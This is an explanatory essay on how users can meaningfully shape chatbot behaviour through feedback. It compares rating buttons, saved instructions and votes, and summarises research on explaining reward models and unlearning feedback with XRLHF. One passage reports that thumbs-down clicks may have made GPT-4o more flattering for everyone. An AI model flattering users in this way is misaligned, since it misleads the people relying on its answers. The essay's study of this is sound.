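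1. The user can say what they mean.
2. The feedback has an effect.
3. The user can see that effect.
4. The user can undo it.
5. The user knows its scope, meaning whether it applies only to them or to everyone.

Without the first two, a user has no control. If a patient dislikes a summary because its language is too technical, but can only click thumbs-down, the chatbot could learn to write shorter or friendlier summaries instead. Some participants in the second email experiment complained that they could only mark predictions right or wrong, when they wanted to tell the classifier why.

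Users need to be able to say how widely a reason applies. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) describes an expert who chooses one job candidate because they have a PhD and many publications, and another because they have long industrial experience. Both reasons are sincere, but each applies only to similar candidates. The paper proposes a database search interface in which people mark the rows they want and the columns that decided their choice, either for the whole search or for a single row. Users shouldn't always have to give reasons, though, since people sometimes don't know their own.

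The second condition requires that feedback count under a rule the user could know, and that different feedback could have led to a different result. Users don't have to get their way, just as a vote still counts when it is on the losing side. A developer may have good grounds for rejecting feedback, for example if it comes from fifty accounts run by one company or if a patient has misread the dose.

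Users need to see the effect of their feedback because even clear feedback can go wrong. For example, when a patient asks for simpler language, the chatbot may start leaving out the names of drugs. If the patient notices, they can ask for the names back. People in the face and text experiments saw changes where there were none, so the best evidence is a direct comparison between answers with and without the feedback. However, a manipulator could use this comparison to find out which votes work. Reporting the combined effect of many users' feedback would reveal less to manipulators, but also less to each honest user.

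Being able to undo feedback matters because people discover mistakes late and change their minds. Undoing can mean deleting the record of the feedback, so that no future model learns from it, or removing its influence from a model already trained on it. Deleting the record is easy if the developer knows whose feedback it was, but removing the influence is much harder. A user who clicks "delete" may reasonably think they have done both.

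Users need to know whose results their feedback will change before they decide what to say. Someone who wants vegan recipes, for example, may not want everyone else to get them.

### A button, a saved instruction and a vote

The table compares three common or proposed forms of feedback, which meet these conditions to very different degrees. One is a thumbs-down on a bad summary. Another is a saved instruction, "keep my summaries under 100 words", which the chatbot's software adds to the user's later prompts. The third is a vote in which a million users decide whether summaries should list side effects by default, and the developer has promised to follow the result.

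| Condition | Thumbs-down button | Saved instruction | Vote among a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what they mean | Only that something is wrong | Yes, in their own words | Only by choosing an option on offer |
| Has an effect | Depends on the developer | Usually, from the next conversation | Yes, but one vote makes very little difference |
| See the effect | No | Yes, by turning it off and asking again | They see the result, not their own part in it |
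| Undo it | Often not | Yes, by deleting it | Only through another vote |
| Know its scope | Often not | Yes, this user | Yes, everyone |

The saved instruction does best, partly because it changes only what the chatbot reads and so avoids the hard problem of changing what training has taught it. Deleting the instruction removes its effect completely because no model ever learned from it. But an instruction can't give the chatbot an ability it lacks, so "Always get the dose right" may change nothing, even though it is clear.

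The thumbs-down button serves users worst of the three, although it may be the most powerful. Users' clicks may have helped make GPT-4o more flattering for everyone in April 2025, and nobody who clicked could foresee this or undo it.

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, studied how feedback buttons worked in early ChatGPT. In May 2023 they surveyed 526 users, mostly young and European and often recruited because they had given feedback. Of these, 76 per cent had used the thumbs buttons, 63 per cent had rated a regenerated answer against the original, and 29 per cent had written a comment. Of the 152 people who had written comments, only 11 per cent reported any follow-up from OpenAI, and nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had addressed their reasons for writing. That is what one would expect from people who can't see what effect their comments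 had.

Users could not change their feedback after sending it or discuss it with each other in the interface. A year later, OpenAI had added preset complaint categories and side-by-side comparisons, but Cooper and Zafiroglu found the basic functions much the same. Their findings are dated, since chat products change quickly, but they are still a guide to what to check in a provider's current terms: whether a rating goes into training, whether the conversation goes with it, whether the user can refuse or withdraw, and whether withdrawal affects models that have already been trained.

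### Showing what a reward model has learned

A developer who does train on users' feedback could show its effect through the reward model. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, explain a reward model's choice between two answers by changing the answers slightly and seeing whether the choice changes. They use a list of 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, the method works like this:

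1. A language model finds the words in an answer that bear on the attribute.
2. It rewrites the answer around those words, making the higher-scoring answer worse in that respect or the lower-scoring one better.
3. The reward model scores the rewritten answer, and the researchers compare this score with that of the other original answer.

A rewritten answer is a counterfactual if it flips the preference and a semifactual if it doesn't. In one example, a student asks for advice about exams. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowered its score but kept it above the other answer's, while making it encourage cheating dropped its score below the other's.

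Suppose a reward model scores hospital summary A at 1.2 and summary B at 0.2. Removing the aspirin warning from A lowers its score to −0.3, which puts it below B. Giving A a colder tone instead lowers its score only to 0.9, so A still ranks first. If A's score without the warning had been 0.9 before nurses gave feedback and −0.3 afterward, the nurses would have good evidence that the model had learned to reward the warning. Repeating the test on many pairs shows how sensitive the model is to each attribute.

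The method needs only a reward model's scores, not its internal calculations, so an outside auditor could use it if the developer allowed queries. Jiang and colleagues tested it on three small reward models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, using 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. Its explanations can mislead if a rewrite changes more than one attribute. Removing the aspirin warning also makes the summary shorter, and the score may have changed for that reason. The list of attributes also has to include the one that affected the score. A change in the reward model doesn't guarantee a change in the chatbot, so users would still need to compare the chatbot's answers before and after training.

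### Tracing a bad answer and unlearning its causes

To undo the effect of feedback, a developer first has to find the feedback that caused it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, December 2025) describes XRLHF, a method that starts from a bad answer and searches for the comparisons that led the reward model to score it highly.

The reward model turns each answer into a list of features, φ, just before it calculates the score. XRLHF represents a training comparison by the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. It then looks for comparisons whose weighted average reproduces the features of the bad answer:

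φ(bad answer) = Σᵢ ωᵢ · (φ(preferredᵢ) − φ(rejectedᵢ))

The weights ωᵢ can't be negative and must add up to 1. Many sets of comparisons might satisfy this, so the algorithm adds comparisons one at a time, nearest first, until a weighted average of them matches the features. If no average can match exactly, the algorithm targets the closest point an average can reach.

Suppose there are only two features, friendliness and brevity, and the bad summary scores 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second. In one comparison, raters preferred an answer that was friendlier by 1, and in another they preferred an answer that was briefer by 1. Multiplying the first difference by 0.6 and the second by 0.4, then adding the results, gives the bad summary's feature scores. If the reward model gives 2 points per unit of friendliness and 1 per unit of brevity, the summary's reward is 1.6, with 1.2 from the friendliness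 comparison and 0.4 from the brevity comparison.

XRLHF then trains the reward model to lower the probability of the recorded choices in the comparisons it has found. Finally, it trains the policy on the reward model's new scores, but only for prompts that had received bad answers. A KL penalty discourages the policy from changing its answers to the other prompts.

The researchers tried this on four combinations of model and task, using 500 extra prompts for each. They added it to two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers on new prompts to those of the model before RLHF.

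| Task and model | PPO | PPO with XRLHF | ReMax | ReMax with XRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, OPT 1.3B | 68.0% | 78.5% | 66.9% | 76.1% |
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | 67.5% | 76.5% | 66.8% | 80.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 70.4% | 79.2% | 71.2% | 80.4% |
| Summaries, Llama 2 7B | 68.4% | 72.5% | 67.9% | 78.1% |

The gains range from 4 to 13 points. A second set of results, scored by reward models, shows similar gains but is less independent, because the same reward models were used to select the bad answers for XRLHF to correct. People helped choose the threshold for a bad answer, but no users took part, and the models are small and old.

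GPT-4 preferred the new answers to the old ones 73 to 81 per cent of the time on the prompts that had received bad answers. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that XRLHF finds the right comparisons. The evidence is indirect, because extra training aimed at the bad answers might have helped even if XRLHF had traced them to the wrong comparisons. Unlearning an equal number of randomly chosen comparisons would be a stronger test.

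The tracing also seems to depend on an arbitrary choice. The comparisons are differences between answers' features, so adding the same amount to every answer's features changes neither the comparisons nor the reward model's predictions. But it does change the features of the bad answer, and the algorithm could then trace that answer to different comparisons.

Unlearning also differs from withdrawing feedback. Suppose a nurse's comparison taught the reward model to prefer A with probability 0.73. Training in reverse lowers this to 0.5 and then, if it continues, makes the model prefer B. Withdrawing the comparison would leave the model as if it had never been trained on it, and that model might still prefer A because other nurses chose A. Retraining without the comparison achieves this exactly but takes far more computation. XRLHF could also be slow on large datasets. The proven upper limit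 on its running time grows with the number of comparisons to the power 4.5, so ten times as much data could take about 30,000 times as long in the worst case.

### Control by each user or by all of them

A saved instruction gives a user full control over their own summaries, while voting gives each user a small influence over summaries that everyone shares. The argument for individual control is that people want different summaries. A retired pharmacist and a worried teenager may both be right about what they want, and averaging their preferences would produce a summary that suits neither of them.

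How much a system should adapt to one person depends partly on how much feedback that person gives. Suppose a patient's ideal summary length typically differs by 50 words from an average that the developer knows. Each rating gives an estimate of that patient's ideal length that is typically off by 150 words. The table shows the chatbot's typical error, in words, if it used the average for everyone, only this patient's ratings, or the best weighted mix of the two.

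| Ratings from this patient | Average for everyone | Patient's ratings only | Weighted mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 87 | 43 |
| 9 | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| 36 | 50 | 25 | 22 |

When a user has given few ratings, adapting only to those ratings works worse than not adapting at all, and combining the user's preferences with general ones always works best. This favours a system that starts from what most people want and moves towards each user as they give more feedback.

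The calculation assumes that a patient's errors are random. If a patient wrongly believes they should take a drug once a day and keeps correcting the chatbot on this point, more feedback makes the summaries worse, and nobody else sees the mistake. The same can happen when a user rewards flattery or, like a few of the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment, harmful encouragement.

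One remedy is for the system to question feedback before accepting it. Dix and colleagues describe skeptical learning, in which the system responds to an apparent contradiction by showing the user a very similar earlier case that the user had judged differently. The user can then withdraw the new judgement, revise the old one or explain the difference. The hospital chatbot could show the patient the words "twice a day" in the letter. This helps only when the system has something to check the feedback against, which it has for doses but often lacks for tastes or opinions.

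Shared control protects people from some of their own mistakes, because others don't make the same ones. It also helps people who never give feedback. But each person has very little influence. If a million other people vote and each is equally likely to choose either side, the chance that one more vote would break a tie is √(2 / (π · 1,000,000)), or about 1 in 1,250. If the probabilities are instead 51 and 49 per cent, the chance is effectively zero.

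Training on comparisons has no such threshold, but one person still has almost no influence. If 600,000 of a million users prefer summaries that include side effects, a Bradley-Terry model fits a score difference of log(600,000 / 400,000), or 0.405. If a thousand users switch to the majority, the difference rises only to 0.410. Suppose instead that only the 5,000 patients who take blood thinners vote on how to summarise letters about these drugs, and they split 3,000 to 2,000. A thousand of them switching to the majority would raise the difference from 0.405 to 1.39. Limiting a vote to the people it affects gives each of them more control, though somebody has to decide who is affected. It also makes the vote easier for a small group to control, so developers may want to limit any one user's influence.

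People can also share control by writing principles together, such as "every dose must come from the letter". The main advantage over a vote is that people can influence each other. A nurse who explains why doses go wrong may persuade a thousand others. People can also see what a written principle covers, criticise it and revise it. Cooper and Zafiroglu favour this kind of discussion over isolated ratings, and mention that OpenAI and Anthropic have experimented with democratic methods. But they doubt that discussing rules for a model's outputs would do much to change who holds power, and want companies to discuss with the public what these systems are for.

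Principles have weaknesses that votes don't. People who speak well and have time to attend can dominate the discussion. Everyone may agree on "Be clear and complete" because it leaves open how much clarity to give up for completeness, which the developer then decides in training. The participants also can't see whether the chatbot follows their principle unless someone tests it, for example by changing the dose in a letter and checking the summary.

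Personal instructions can govern some matters and shared principles others. Length and tone mostly affect the reader, who can judge them at once, so a hospital could leave them to each patient. A patient who hasn't read the letter can't judge whether the summary gives the right dose, so a shared principle should set which source the chatbot takes doses from. A request never to mention side effects is harder to assign, because the patient may know that such lists make them anxious but may not recognise a dangerous reaction without one. A shared principle could allow the request except for side effects that need urgent treatment, and have the chatbot ask after a few months whether the patient still wants it.
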